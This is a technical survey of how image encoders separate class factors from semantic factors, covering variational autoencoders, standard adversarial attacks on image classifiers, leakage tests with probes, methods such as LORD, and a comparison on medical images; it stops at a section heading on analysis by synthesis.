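# Separating class and semantic factors in images, and its use against adversarial manipulation

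## What class and semantic factors are, and how attacks on image classifiers are measured

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a label such as "dog" or "7" to an image. Someone who controls the image can often make the classifier assign the wrong label with a change too small for a person to notice. Some defences first encode the image in two parts. The class factor should determine the label, and the semantic factor should hold whatever varies among images with the same label, such as pose, colour or background. Researchers call this kind of separation *disentanglement*.

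### One digit, two factors

The class factor of a handwritten 7 is its identity as a 7. Its semantic factors include the slant of the long stroke and the width of the pen, which the same writer would carry over to a 4. *Semi-Supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models* (2014) separated these factors on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. Its model represented the semantic factors as a code. Varying a two-number code between −5 and 5 while keeping the label fixed produced the same digit in different handwriting styles. When the code was instead fixed at the value inferred from a test image, changing the label produced the other digits in that image's handwriting.

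Write $c$ for the class factor, $s$ for the semantic factor and $g$ for the network that turns the pair back into an image, so that $x = g(c, s)$. A useful split has to meet three demands:

- *Sufficiency*: $c$ alone is enough to predict the label $y$.
- *Independence*: $s$ carries no information about the label. In symbols, $I(s; y) = 0$, where the mutual information $I$ is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other.
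- *Reconstruction*: $g(c, s)$ gives back the image.

*Demystifying Inter-Class Disentanglement* (Gabbay and Hoshen, 2019) uses nearly this model and requires zero mutual information between the two codes. It also allows a third code for features that are typical of a class but don't define it, such as the colours of shoes. *Disentangling Domain and Content* (2022) addresses a related problem, separating what a group of images has in common from what is specific to each image. It too requires that the codes be sufficient to recover the input and that the individual part be independent of the shared part.

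Any two of the demands are easy to meet. If $c$ is the label, only independence fails when $s$ is a copy of the whole image, and only reconstruction fails when $s$ is a constant. The main problem in practice is leakage, meaning class information that stays in $s$ or semantic information that stays in $c$. The usual test, which Gabbay and Hoshen run in both directions, is to train a new classifier to predict the label from $s$ alone. High accuracy proves leakage, but accuracy near chance is weaker evidence that there is none, because a better classifier might have found class information in $s$.

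### When class and background go together

Suppose half the images in a training set show cows and half show camels, with 90% of the cows on grass and 90% of the camels on sand. Background is ordinarily a semantic factor, since a cow on a beach is still a cow. But guessing the animal from the background alone would be right 90% of the time, and the background carries about 0.53 of the one bit needed to identify the animal. Independence therefore fails if $s$ records the background, and reconstruction fails if neither code does. The remaining option is to record the background in $c$, which formally meets all three requirements but makes the class factor partly a description of the background.

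*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) proved a general version of this. If two factors $a$ and $b$ share information, $I(a; b) > 0$, and training forces their codes $z_a$ and $z_b$ to be independent, then at least one code cannot contain all the information about its own factor, so $I(z_k; k) < H(k)$ for $k = a$ or $k = b$, where the entropy $H$ is the total uncertainty in the factor. The paper measured the effect on a toy problem with two noisy quantities whose correlation was 0.8. Plain regression explained 91.9% of the variance on such data and 87.6% once the correlation was removed. Forcing the codes to be independent reduced those figures to 69.8% and 65.0%.

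The proposed remedy is conditional independence. Among images of cows, the class code should not vary with the semantic code, and the same should hold among images with grass. On the toy problem, this gave 90.9% both with and without the correlation. On photographs of faces in which most of the men smiled and most of the women did not, an ordinary classifier failed to recognise 49% of the unsmiling men, and conditional independence reduced this to 25%. However, the method needs labels for both factors, though not necessarily on every image, and most image collections lack labels for background or pose.

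*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) relaxes the assumption that factors are independent, arguing that it is unrealistic for natural data. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) goes further and lets the varying part of an image depend on the fixed part. It proves that training on pairs of images that differ only in the varying part can still recover the fixed part, up to an invertible re-coding. A security paper that assumes strict independence in natural photographs may therefore be assuming something the data do not satisfy, and some leakage in its results should be expected.

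### Words that change meaning from paper to paper

The literature has no settled names for the two factors, and some names are used with opposite meanings. *Self-Supervised Adversarial Example Detection by Disentangled Representation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses "semantic feature" for the part that does not determine the class. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) applies "semantic" to the logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. *Class-Disentanglement and Applications in Adversarial Detection and Defense* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses "class-essential" and "class-redundant" information instead. Gabbay and Hoshen use "content" for the part that varies within a class, while von Kügelgen and colleagues use it for the part that stays fixed.

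| Source | Nearest term to "class factor" | Nearest term to "semantic factor" |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | class feature | semantic feature |
| Yang and colleagues | class-essential part | class-redundant part |
| Gabbay and Hoshen | class | content |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | content | style |
| Jacobsen and colleagues | semantic variables | nuisance variables |

The terms are used inconsistently, even within one work. *Adversarial Autoencoders* (2015) describes separating label from style, then captions the result "content and style". The survey *Learning Disentangled Representations in the Imaging Domain* (2021) uses "content" for geometry and "style" for appearance, such as colour and intensity, and this division need not follow class.

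A different pair of terms, robust and non-robust features, causes more serious confusion because it comes from the study of attacks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that computes a number from an image. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \geq \rho > 0$. It is robust if the correlation survives the worst change $\delta$ that the attacker may make:

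$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta} \; y f(x + \delta)\right] \geq \gamma > 0.$$

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Both kinds predict the label, so by the demand of independence neither belongs in $s$.

The evidence that non-robust features are predictive comes from an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They altered each training image slightly until a standard classifier gave it a different label, relabelled the image to match, and trained a new classifier on the result. The new labels looked wrong to a person, but the new classifier did well on the original, correctly labelled test images.

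Researchers still disagree about how to interpret that result. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are small pieces of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in the ordinary sense, since useful features should support good representations on their own. According to *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), some attacks exploit no such feature and only hit blind spots specific to one set of network weights. None of these accounts equates "non-robust" with "semantic".

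### Autoencoders and variational autoencoders

Most defences in this field use an autoencoder, a pair of networks called the encoder and the decoder. The encoder compresses an image $x$ into a latent code $z$, a vector that usually has far fewer entries than the image has pixels. The decoder turns $z$ back into an image $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts both networks until the reconstruction error, for instance $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$, is small on the training images. Designers separate class from semantics by dividing $z$ into $c$ and $s$, or by giving each factor its own encoder.

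An autoencoder trained only on clean images should reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly, so its reconstruction error can be used to detect attacks. Zhang and colleagues point out that this method is weak because autoencoders generalise too well. They reconstruct images with many kinds of small disturbances quite faithfully, including attacked images.

In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder produces a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each entry of the code, and the entry itself is a random draw from that normal distribution. Yang and colleagues train theirs to minimise

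$$-\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] + \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z|x) \,\|\, p(z)\right).$$

The first term measures how well the decoder reconstructs the image $x$ from a code $z$. The encoder's distribution over codes for $x$ is $q(z|x)$, and $p(x|z)$ is the probability that the decoder assigns to $x$ given $z$. If the decoder's pixel noise is normal with fixed variance, the term is the squared reconstruction error up to constants.

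The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the encoder's distribution lies from a fixed one, $p(z)$, nearly always the standard normal. For normal distributions it works out to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_i^2\right),$$

which is zero only when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1. A code like that is the same for all images and so contains nothing about any of them. The term therefore puts a price on information, and $\beta$ sets the price. The original VAE has $\beta = 1$. Larger values push the entries of the code to vary separately, usually at the cost of blurrier images.

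The standard normal prior treats all entries of the code as independent, which is a problem when factors are correlated, as in the example of cows and camels. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) observes that a model with such a prior generates every combination of two correlated factors, including combinations that never occur in the data. A perfectly disentangled model then fits the data worse than an entangled one, so the training objective may work against the split it is supposed to encourage. The objective also does not use labels, so getting the class into $c$ and out of $s$ requires further training terms.

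### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

Let $F(x)$ be the label that a classifier gives to $x$. An adversarial example is an image $x' = x + \delta$ with $F(x') \neq F(x)$ and $\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon$. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is a proxy for what people care about, that the image still shows what it showed before. Jacobsen and colleagues include this condition in the definition by adding an oracle, such as a human judge, whose label for $x'$ must differ from the classifier's.

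The two most common norms are L∞, the largest change to any single pixel value, and L2, the square root of the sum of squared changes. An image from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing every value by 0.01 gives an L∞ distance of 0.01 and an L2 distance of about 0.55. A budget $\varepsilon$ is therefore meaningless without its norm, and budgets do not carry over between datasets. Zhang and colleagues use an L∞ budget of 0.01 for some attacks on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for the same attacks on MNIST.

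These are the attacks that recur in the literature:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step. It computes how the classifier's loss $L$ changes with each pixel and moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss: $x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps of the same kind and after each one pulls the image back to within $\varepsilon$ of the original.
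- DeepFool treats the boundaries between classes as locally flat and steps towards the nearest one until the label flips, which tends to give a very small perturbation.
- Carlini–Wagner (CW) minimises the size of $\delta$ plus a penalty that vanishes once a wrong class has the highest score.
- AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, three that use gradients and one that only queries the classifier's outputs, and counts an image as safe only if all four fail.

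An undefended classifier mislabels most images under these attacks. Robust accuracy is the share of test images a classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. The CIFAR-10 network that Zhang and colleagues attacked labelled 86.9% of clean test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 26.7% under PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.01, 9.2% under FGSM with a budget five times larger, 5.4% under DeepFool and 0.1% under CW.

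The standard countermeasure is adversarial training, which fits the classifier's parameters $\theta$ to the worst perturbation of each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right].$$

Adversarial training makes classifiers more robust to attacks but reduces their accuracy on clean images. *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) compares it with ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training gave 95.1% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% under an L∞ attack, while adversarial training gave 90.0% and 39.9%. Two-factor defences are appealing partly because they might offer a better trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness.

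### What the attacker knows, and how to score a defence

Every robustness figure depends on what the attacker has access to. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has the classifier (the victim model) but not the defence placed around it, which might be a detector or a network that cleans the image first. A white-box attacker has both. An adaptive attack is a white-box attack designed for the particular defence under test. Against a detector that raises the alarm when a score $r(x')$ is high, for instance, the attacker could search for the $\delta$ that maximises

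$$L(x + \delta, y) - \lambda \, r(x + \delta),$$

with $\lambda$ setting how much to care about staying hidden. The difference can be total. MagNet, an early detector that relied on an autoencoder's reconstruction error, reported good results until others built attacks for it, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as failing to resist adaptive attacks at all. A grey-box result measures protection against someone who does not know that the defence exists.

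A detector's true positive rate is the share of attacked inputs that it flags, and its true negative rate is the share of clean inputs that it does not flag. Both depend on the threshold the designer sets. The AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attacked input a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect ranking.

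None of these numbers reflects how rare attacks are. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and correctly passes 95% of harmless images, and one input in a thousand is an attack. Out of 100,000 inputs, it catches 95 of the 100 attacks but also flags 4,995 harmless images, so fewer than one in fifty flagged images is an attack.

### Why the two factors should disagree

If an attack on the handwritten 7 makes the classifier output "1", a class factor computed from that classifier changes from 7 to 1. The semantic factors, such as slant and pen width, barely change because the attacker altered the image so little. From the class and semantic factors together, the decoder produces a 1 in the original handwriting, while the input still looks like a 7. The distance between the input and the rebuilt image should therefore be large for attacked images and small for clean ones. Zhang and colleagues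 built a detector on the premise that attacks cause misclassification without changing semantics. Yang and colleagues split images directly and found a similar pattern, with PGD's perturbations falling mainly in the class-essential part.

Only the comparison with the input exposes the attack, because the class and semantic factors do not conflict with each other. If they are independent, $s$ fits every class equally well, so a 1 in this handwriting is a valid image. Robust and non-robust features can be checked against each other directly, since both predict a label. Wang and colleagues encode an image into a robust half and a non-robust half, predict the class from each, and call the image adversarial if the predictions differ.

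Leakage of the class into $s$ undermines the longer route, because the decoder can then take the 7 from $s$, ignore the false $c$, and rebuild the input almost perfectly. Jacobsen and colleagues produced an extreme case with a fully invertible network, whose outputs retain everything about the image. They treated the logits as one part and all remaining outputs as the other. The network classified about as well as VGG-19, with a top-1 error of 29.5% against 28.7% on ImageNet, a large photo benchmark. They combined the logits of one image with the remaining outputs of a second and ran the network backwards. The resulting pictures looked like the second image, but the network gave them exactly the class scores of the first.

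So the logits were good enough for classification but had almost no influence on the image. Reconstruction from both parts was perfect, but its error can't be used to detect attacks, because an invertible network reconstructs attacked and clean images exactly and the error is always zero. A detector based on reconstruction error needs a decoder that reconstructs clean images well but does badly when the factors are mismatched.

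The premise also assumes that the attacker targets only the classifier. An adaptive attacker can use part of the budget to alter $s$ as well, searching for a perturbation that produces a wrong label but a rebuilt image close to the input. Only an adaptive attack can test whether a budget of, say, 0.01 is large enough for this.

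## How training forces class and semantic factors apart

Researchers working on image generation and representation learning, not security, developed several methods to make an autoencoder put the class in $c$ and everything else in $s$. Nearly all of these methods need labels, and each has a typical failure in which the networks satisfy the training objective without separating the factors.

### Why images alone are not enough

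Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no algorithm can discover the factors from unlabelled images without assumptions about both the model and the data. They showed that if two or more independent factors $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ generate the images, there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, even though every entry of $f(z)$ depends on every entry of $z$.

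Two factors are enough to see why. Let $z_1$ be the slant of a digit and $z_2$ the pen width, both standard normal and independent, and define

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The new pair is also standard normal and independent. A decoder that first undoes this rotation produces the same images with the same frequencies. If a code separates slant from width, it mixes $z_1'$ with $z_2'$, and the images cannot show which pair is the real one. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that the result holds even with infinitely many images.

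The theorem covers arbitrary models, and real images may have structure that favours the correct separation. To test how much the assumptions built into existing methods help, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six VAE-based methods on seven datasets with 50 random seeds per setting. The seed and penalty strength seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no way to identify the good models without labels.

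With labels, the algorithm trains on pairs $(x, y)$. If $c$ must predict $y$ and be interchangeable among images of the same class, a rotation that mixes class with slant no longer works, because the mixed code would vary within the class. However, labels only separate $c$ from $s$. Slant and width can still be mixed inside $s$, which does not harm a defence that only needs $s$ to exclude class information.

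A more awkward ambiguity is that a model could give left-leaning 7s the same semantic code as right-leaning 4s. Then $s$ would be independent of the class and every image would reconstruct perfectly, but moving a 7's handwriting to a 4 would reverse the slant. *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* (2017) describes an ambiguity that exists regardless of the learning algorithm, and warns that factors may not transfer from one image to another.

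### Swapping codes between images

With reconstruction as the only goal, $s$ can hold the entire image and the decoder can ignore $c$. Mathieu, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Disentangling factors of variation in deep representations using adversarial training*, prevented this by exchanging codes between images. Each training step uses two images $x_1$ and $x_1'$ of one class and an image $x_2$ that may come from another:

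1. The decoder rebuilds $x_1$ from its own codes, $s_1$ and $c_1$.
2. It rebuilds $x_1$ again from $s_1$ and $c_1'$, the class code of the other image in the class. Pose or lighting stored in $c_1'$ would be wrong for $x_1$, so this step discourages semantic information in the class code.
3. It combines $s_1$ with $c_2$. There is no correct image to compare the result with, because nobody has photographed the second object in the first one's pose. A *discriminator* $D$, a network trained to tell real images from generated ones, receives the result together with the label $y_2$ and estimates whether it is a real image of that class.

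The encoder and decoder minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(x|s, c)\right] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(s|x, c) \,\|\, p(s)\right) + \lambda L_{\mathrm{gan}},$$

where $L_{\mathrm{gan}} = \log D(x, y) + \log(1 - D(g(c_2, s_1), y_2))$, and the discriminator maximises $L_{\mathrm{gan}}$. The reconstruction term stops the codes from losing the image. The divergence limits the information in $s$ and makes it possible to sample new semantic codes. The last term stops the decoder from ignoring $c$, because a copy of the first object under the second object's label would not fool $D$. Without that term, the model did not learn to separate the factors.

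To measure how much class information leaked into $s$, Mathieu and colleagues trained a new two-layer network to predict the class from $s$. On NORB, a set of photographs of toys in five categories, the network was right 20.1% of the time, against 20.0% for guessing. On a set of faces of 28 people, the network and guessing were both right 3.6% of the time. Accuracy from the class codes was 86.5% on NORB and 99.9% on the faces.

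Those numbers look excellent, but the discriminator receives only decoded images. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation with Cycle-Consistent Variational Auto-Encoders*, objected that such training may train the decoder to ignore class information in $s$ without training the encoder to remove it. The generated images would look right either way, but anyone using $s$ as a class-free code would be misled if it still contained class information.

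Their alternative acts on the encoder. It draws a random $s$, decodes it with the class codes of two unrelated images, encodes both results and penalises the distance between the two semantic codes. This didn't remove all the leakage. When Gabbay and Hoshen tested the method on Cars3D, a set of rendered images of 183 car models, a classifier identified the model from $s$ 8% of the time, where chance is below 1%. On NORB it identified the class 27% of the time. Their version of NORB used much finer classes, so chance was again below 1%.

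Swapping can also work without labels. *Disentangling Factors of Variation by Mixing Them* (2017) mixed features from two images at random, trained the decoder against a discriminator, and reported success on digits, cartoon figures and faces. Given the impossibility theorem, that success must depend on assumptions in the architecture and on structure in the data. This training also doesn't designate any of the resulting parts as the class.

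### Training a classifier against the encoder

Hadad, Wolf and Shahar (2017), in *Two-Step Disentanglement for Financial Data*, placed the adversary on the code instead of the image. In the first step, they trained an encoder for $c$ together with a classifier, using only the labels, and then froze it. In the second step, they trained an encoder for $s$ and a decoder, while an adversarial classifier tried to predict $y$ from $s$. The encoder and decoder minimise

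$$L_{\mathrm{rec}} - \lambda L_{\mathrm{adv}},$$

where $L_{\mathrm{rec}}$ is the squared reconstruction error and $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the adversary's cross-entropy, a measure of how poorly its predicted probabilities fit the labels. The first term keeps the pose and style in $s$, since the frozen class code lacks most of them. The second removes the class from $s$.

The lowest cross-entropy that any classifier can reach from $s$ is the remaining uncertainty about the class, $H(y|s) = H(y) - I(s; y)$. Against the best possible adversary, the objective therefore equals $L_{\mathrm{rec}} + \lambda I(s; y)$ up to a constant, so each bit of class information in $s$ adds $\lambda$ to the loss. A real adversary falls short of that optimum and underestimates how much class information $s$ contains. The encoder can also increase a fixed adversary's error by making the codes of 4s resemble those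 of 9s, but the adversary can still tell the classes apart once it retrains. Hadad and colleagues updated the adversary three times for every update of the other networks because it needed more steps to stabilise.

Freezing the class encoder prevents a different failure. If both encoders trained together, $c$ could absorb the whole image and leave $s$ empty. Reconstruction would then be perfect, and the adversary would have nothing to detect in $s$. However, when Mathieu and colleagues tried a pre-trained class encoder in their system, the generated images got worse.

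On MNIST, a new classifier predicted the digit with 99.2% accuracy from $c$ and 13.0% from $s$, against 10% for guessing. No term in the loss removes semantic information from $c$, and the paper's results on simulated share prices indicate how much can remain. The labels described the market in each period, and the semantic factor was each share's sensitivity to the market. A classifier sorted shares into four groups by sensitivity with 64% accuracy from $s$ and 33% from $c$.

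### Limiting what the semantic code can hold

The decoder already receives the class through $c$, so $s$ does not need to repeat it. An *information bottleneck* discourages this repetition by limiting how much information $s$ can hold. If the limit is too loose, class information leaks into $s$, and if it is too tight, $s$ loses pose and style. Restricting the number of entries in $s$ is a poor way to set the limit, because a single real number can in principle store any amount of detail. According to Jha and colleagues, an earlier method that relied on a small $s$ was extremely sensitive to the number of entries.

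Gabbay and Hoshen's system, LORD (Latent Optimization for Representation Disentanglement), uses noise instead. Its first stage has no encoder. Each class has one code $c_y$, each image has its own code $s_i$, and training adjusts all these codes directly, along with the decoder, to minimise

$$\sum_i \left\| g(c_{y_i}, s_i + \eta_i) - x_i \right\| + \lambda \|s_i\|^2, \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

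All images of a class share the same $c_y$, so it cannot contain anything that varies among them. The noise $\eta_i$ blurs fine detail in $s_i$, and the penalty stops training from making the codes so large that the noise no longer matters. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$, an entry whose mean square is $P$ can convey at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + P/\sigma^2)$ bits.

A VAE's divergence term should have the same effect, but training can weaken it by adjusting the noise level. When Gabbay and Hoshen used the divergence on NORB, 126 of the 128 entries of $s$ collapsed to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other two had large means and very small standard deviations, so they could carry precise information. On Cars3D, with an encoder producing $s$, the divergence let through enough class information for a classifier to identify the car model from $s$ 93% of the time, compared with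 22% under fixed noise.

Replacing the encoder with directly optimised codes brought the figure below 1%, which is chance. The viewing angle was equally unpredictable from $c$. The version with an encoder had *lower* training loss, 13.34 against 13.94, so the objective alone does not explain the cleaner split. Gabbay and Hoshen attribute the difference to how the codes start out. Random codes initially contain no class information, whereas the output of an untrained encoder already depends on the image and therefore on its class.

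New images have no codes, so a second stage trains two encoders to reproduce the codes from the first stage while still reconstructing the images. Optimising new codes for each test image instead gave much worse results: 11% leakage of class into $s$, and the viewing angle could be predicted from $c$ with 50% accuracy.

LORD also assumes that class and semantic factors are uncorrelated. Its successor OverLORD, from *Scaling-up Disentanglement for Image Translation* (2021), drops that assumption by giving the decoder a transformed copy of the image that keeps only attributes correlated with the label. Later security work adapts these ideas by splitting the factors in pixels instead of codes and by using a causal version of the information bottleneck.

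### Working with few labels

LORD needs the class of every training image. Hajimiri, Lotfi and Soleymani Baghshah (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Disentanglement of Class-Related and Class-Independent Factors in VAE*, used labels for only a small share of them. Their model, PartedVAE, divides the class factor into a discrete class $k$ and a continuous code $u$ for variation found only within that class. On MNIST, $u$ captured two ways of writing a 4 and the middle stroke of a 7, while $s$ captured angle and thickness, which all digits share. With averages over images left out for brevity, the model minimises

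$$\begin{aligned} &-\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(x|k,u,s)\right] + \gamma_u \left| D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(u|k,x) \,\|\, p(u|k)) - C_u \right| \\ &+ \gamma_s \left| D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(s|x) \,\|\, p(s)) - C_s \right| + \gamma_h H(q(k|x)) + \gamma_k D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(k) \,\|\, p(k)) \\ &+ \gamma_b \sum_{i<j} \max\left(BC_{ij} - \delta, 0\right). \end{aligned}$$

- The reconstruction term keeps the image recoverable.
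- The terms with $C_u$ and $C_s$ hold each continuous code near an information limit that rises slowly during training. This avoids the poor reconstructions that come from pushing the divergences to zero.
- The entropy $H$ discourages undecided class predictions.
- The divergence for $k$ compares average predictions with the expected class frequencies, so the model can't assign every image to one class.
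- $BC_{ij}$, the Bhattacharyya coefficient, measures how much the distributions of $u$ for classes $i$ and $j$ overlap, from 0 to 1. The penalty applies only above a tolerance $\delta$.

A separate step trains the encoder on the labelled images with ordinary cross-entropy, so that $k$ corresponds to the real classes. The objective does not directly penalise class information in $s$. Both $k$ and $s$ come from the same image features, and only the information limit discourages storing class information in both.

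The main evidence for the split is the Factor score, which measures whether changes in each known factor show up in one entry of the code. It does not measure class leakage into $s$. On dSprites, a set of 737,280 images of simple shapes, the model scored about 0.77 without labels but failed to isolate shape. With 100 shape labels, the score fell to 0.63 because the model overfitted to them. It rose to 0.88 with 3,686 labels, half a percent of the data, and fell to 0.83 when Hajimiri and colleagues removed the overlap penalty. On MNIST, the model reached 95% classification accuracy with 256 labels, compared with 83% for the same architecture trained only on those labelled images.

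### What a probe can prove

Researchers call the classifier in such a leakage test a *probe*. Its accuracy implies a minimum amount of leakage through Fano's inequality. If a probe errs with probability $P_e$ on $K$ classes, then

$$H(y|s) \leq h(P_e) + P_e \log_2(K - 1),$$

where $h(P_e)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the probe is right. The second term covers the uncertainty about which of the other $K - 1$ classes is correct when it is wrong.

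Take ten equally common classes, so that $H(y) = \log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits, and a probe that reads the class from $s$ with 75% accuracy. Then $P_e = 0.25$, $h(0.25) \approx 0.81$ and $0.25 \log_2 9 \approx 0.79$. At most 1.60 bits of uncertainty remain, so

$$I(s; y) \geq 3.32 - 1.60 = 1.72 \text{ bits}.$$

The code contains more than half of the class information, and could contain all 3.32 bits if a better probe would make no errors. For the 13% accuracy that Hadad and colleagues found on MNIST, the same calculation gives a lower limit of only about 0.007 bits, which is too weak to be reassuring by itself.

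Accuracy at chance doesn't prove independence either, since the probe may be too simple. Suppose $s$ has two entries, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the class is A when their signs agree and B when they differ. A linear probe gets 50%, although the two entries together determine the class.

Accuracy can also miss information when classes are unbalanced. Suppose 90% of images are in class A, and $s$ lowers the probability of A to 60% for a quarter of all images and raises it to 100% for the rest. The best guess is always A, so even a perfect probe scores 90%, the same as guessing without $s$. Yet $s$ carries about 0.23 of the 0.47 bits needed to identify the class. Cross-entropy would show this because it falls when the predicted probabilities improve, even if the best guess stays the same.

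Adversarial training makes the problem worse because it trains the encoder against one particular kind of classifier. For example, Gabbay and Hoshen tested DrNet, which trains its encoder against a discriminator that predicts whether two semantic codes come from the same class. A new classifier still identified the car model from DrNet's semantic codes 26% of the time. A convincing leakage test therefore needs several kinds of probe, trained after the encoder is fixed.

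### Penalising dependence directly

A system can estimate the statistical dependence between $c$ and $s$ and add it to the loss, instead of training an adversary to find the class. *Semi-supervised Disentanglement with Independent Vector Variational Autoencoders* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2020) does this for a class vector and a style vector, using labels for a small part of the data. The method also penalizes *total correlation*, which measures how far the entries within a vector are from being independent.

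Such a penalty constrains only the codes it is computed on. VAE methods usually compute it on randomly sampled codes, but their users take the mean code $\mu$ as the representation. Locatello and colleagues found that stronger penalties generally reduced total correlation in the sampled codes but increased it in the mean codes, except in a method that penalised correlation between the means themselves.

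Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared three penalties:

- *Distance correlation* compares the distances between images in one code with those in the other. It is zero only if the codes are independent.
- *MINE*, the mutual information neural estimator, trains a network to distinguish true pairs of codes from shuffled pairs. Its success gives a lower bound on the mutual information, so a weak network underestimates the dependence.
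- *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) measures how different two distributions are.

The form of MMD that Müller and Berens give is an odd choice because it compares the two codes' overall distributions, which is a poor way to measure dependence. For example, two identical codes depend on each other completely but have an MMD of about zero.

### A comparison on medical images

Müller and Berens studied shortcut learning, in which a model uses a confounder, a feature that happens to accompany the correct answer in the training data. Their encoder produces four numbers, two for diagnosing a disease and two for recognising the confounder. Training minimises the classification errors on both tasks plus the dependence penalty. They also tested an adversarial classifier and *rebalancing*, which repeats the rarer training examples until disease and confounder are no longer strongly correlated.

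One task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the confounder. Another was to detect drusen (small deposits under the retina) in eye scans, with an artificial image filter as the confounder. The confounder matched the diagnosis in 95% of training images. In the hardest test set, 95% of images had the combinations that were rare in training. To measure leakage, Müller and Berens tried to predict the confounder from an image's disease code, using the 30 images with the most similar codes. Chance accuracy was 50%.

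| Method | X-rays: AUC on reversed test | X-rays: sex read from disease code | Eye scans: AUC on reversed test | Eye scans: filter read from disease code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 85% | 0.74 | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 67% | 0.90 | 80% |
| Adversarial classifier | 0.64 | 69% | 0.93 | 76% |
| Adversarial classifier + rebalancing | 0.72 | 61% | 0.92 | 65% |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 76% | 0.88 | 77% |
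| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 0.85 | 54% | 0.98 | 55% |
| MINE | 0.85 | 52% | 0.97 | 53% |
| MINE + rebalancing | 0.84 | 50% | 0.97 | 54% |
| MMD | 0.49 | 82% | 0.82 | 88% |
| MMD + rebalancing | 0.77 | 60% | 0.93 | 96% |

Ordinary training did worse than chance on the reversed X-rays. Rebalancing alone restored most of the lost diagnostic accuracy, but sex could still be predicted from the disease code 67% of the time, and the filter 80% of the time. Good classification under a changed distribution is therefore poor evidence that the factors are separate.

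Distance correlation needed rebalancing to work well on the X-rays, likely in part because independence and sufficiency conflict when factors are correlated. If two balanced labels agree 95% of the time, codes that predict both perfectly must share about 0.71 bits of information, so the penalty works against the classification loss. Rebalancing removes most of that conflict. MINE did well without rebalancing, which this conflict doesn't explain, but it was slow to train. It took 501 minutes on a third task with handwritten digits, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

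MMD separated the codes badly. On the digits with rebalancing, the confounder could be read from the main code 98% of the time. Müller and Berens suggest that MMD may be sensitive to how the features are distributed, but a simpler explanation is that it does not measure dependence between the codes.

The benefits also depended on the shortcut's strength. On the digits, no method gained much over ordinary training until the match between label and confounder in training exceeded 85%. All the methods used labels for the confounder, and the study dealt with one known confounder at a time. Müller and Berens warn that a model may rely on another shortcut once training has blocked the first.

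## Classifiers that model each class with its own generator

A classifier with a separate generator for each class can keep class and semantics apart without a penalty on leakage. The class factor is the choice of generator, and the semantic factor is the code that the generator turns into an image. To label a new image, the classifier checks which generator can reproduce it best. This worked well on handwritten digits but has not carried over to photographs. A related design looked robust but failed as soon as other researchers built attacks for it.

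### Analysis by synthesis

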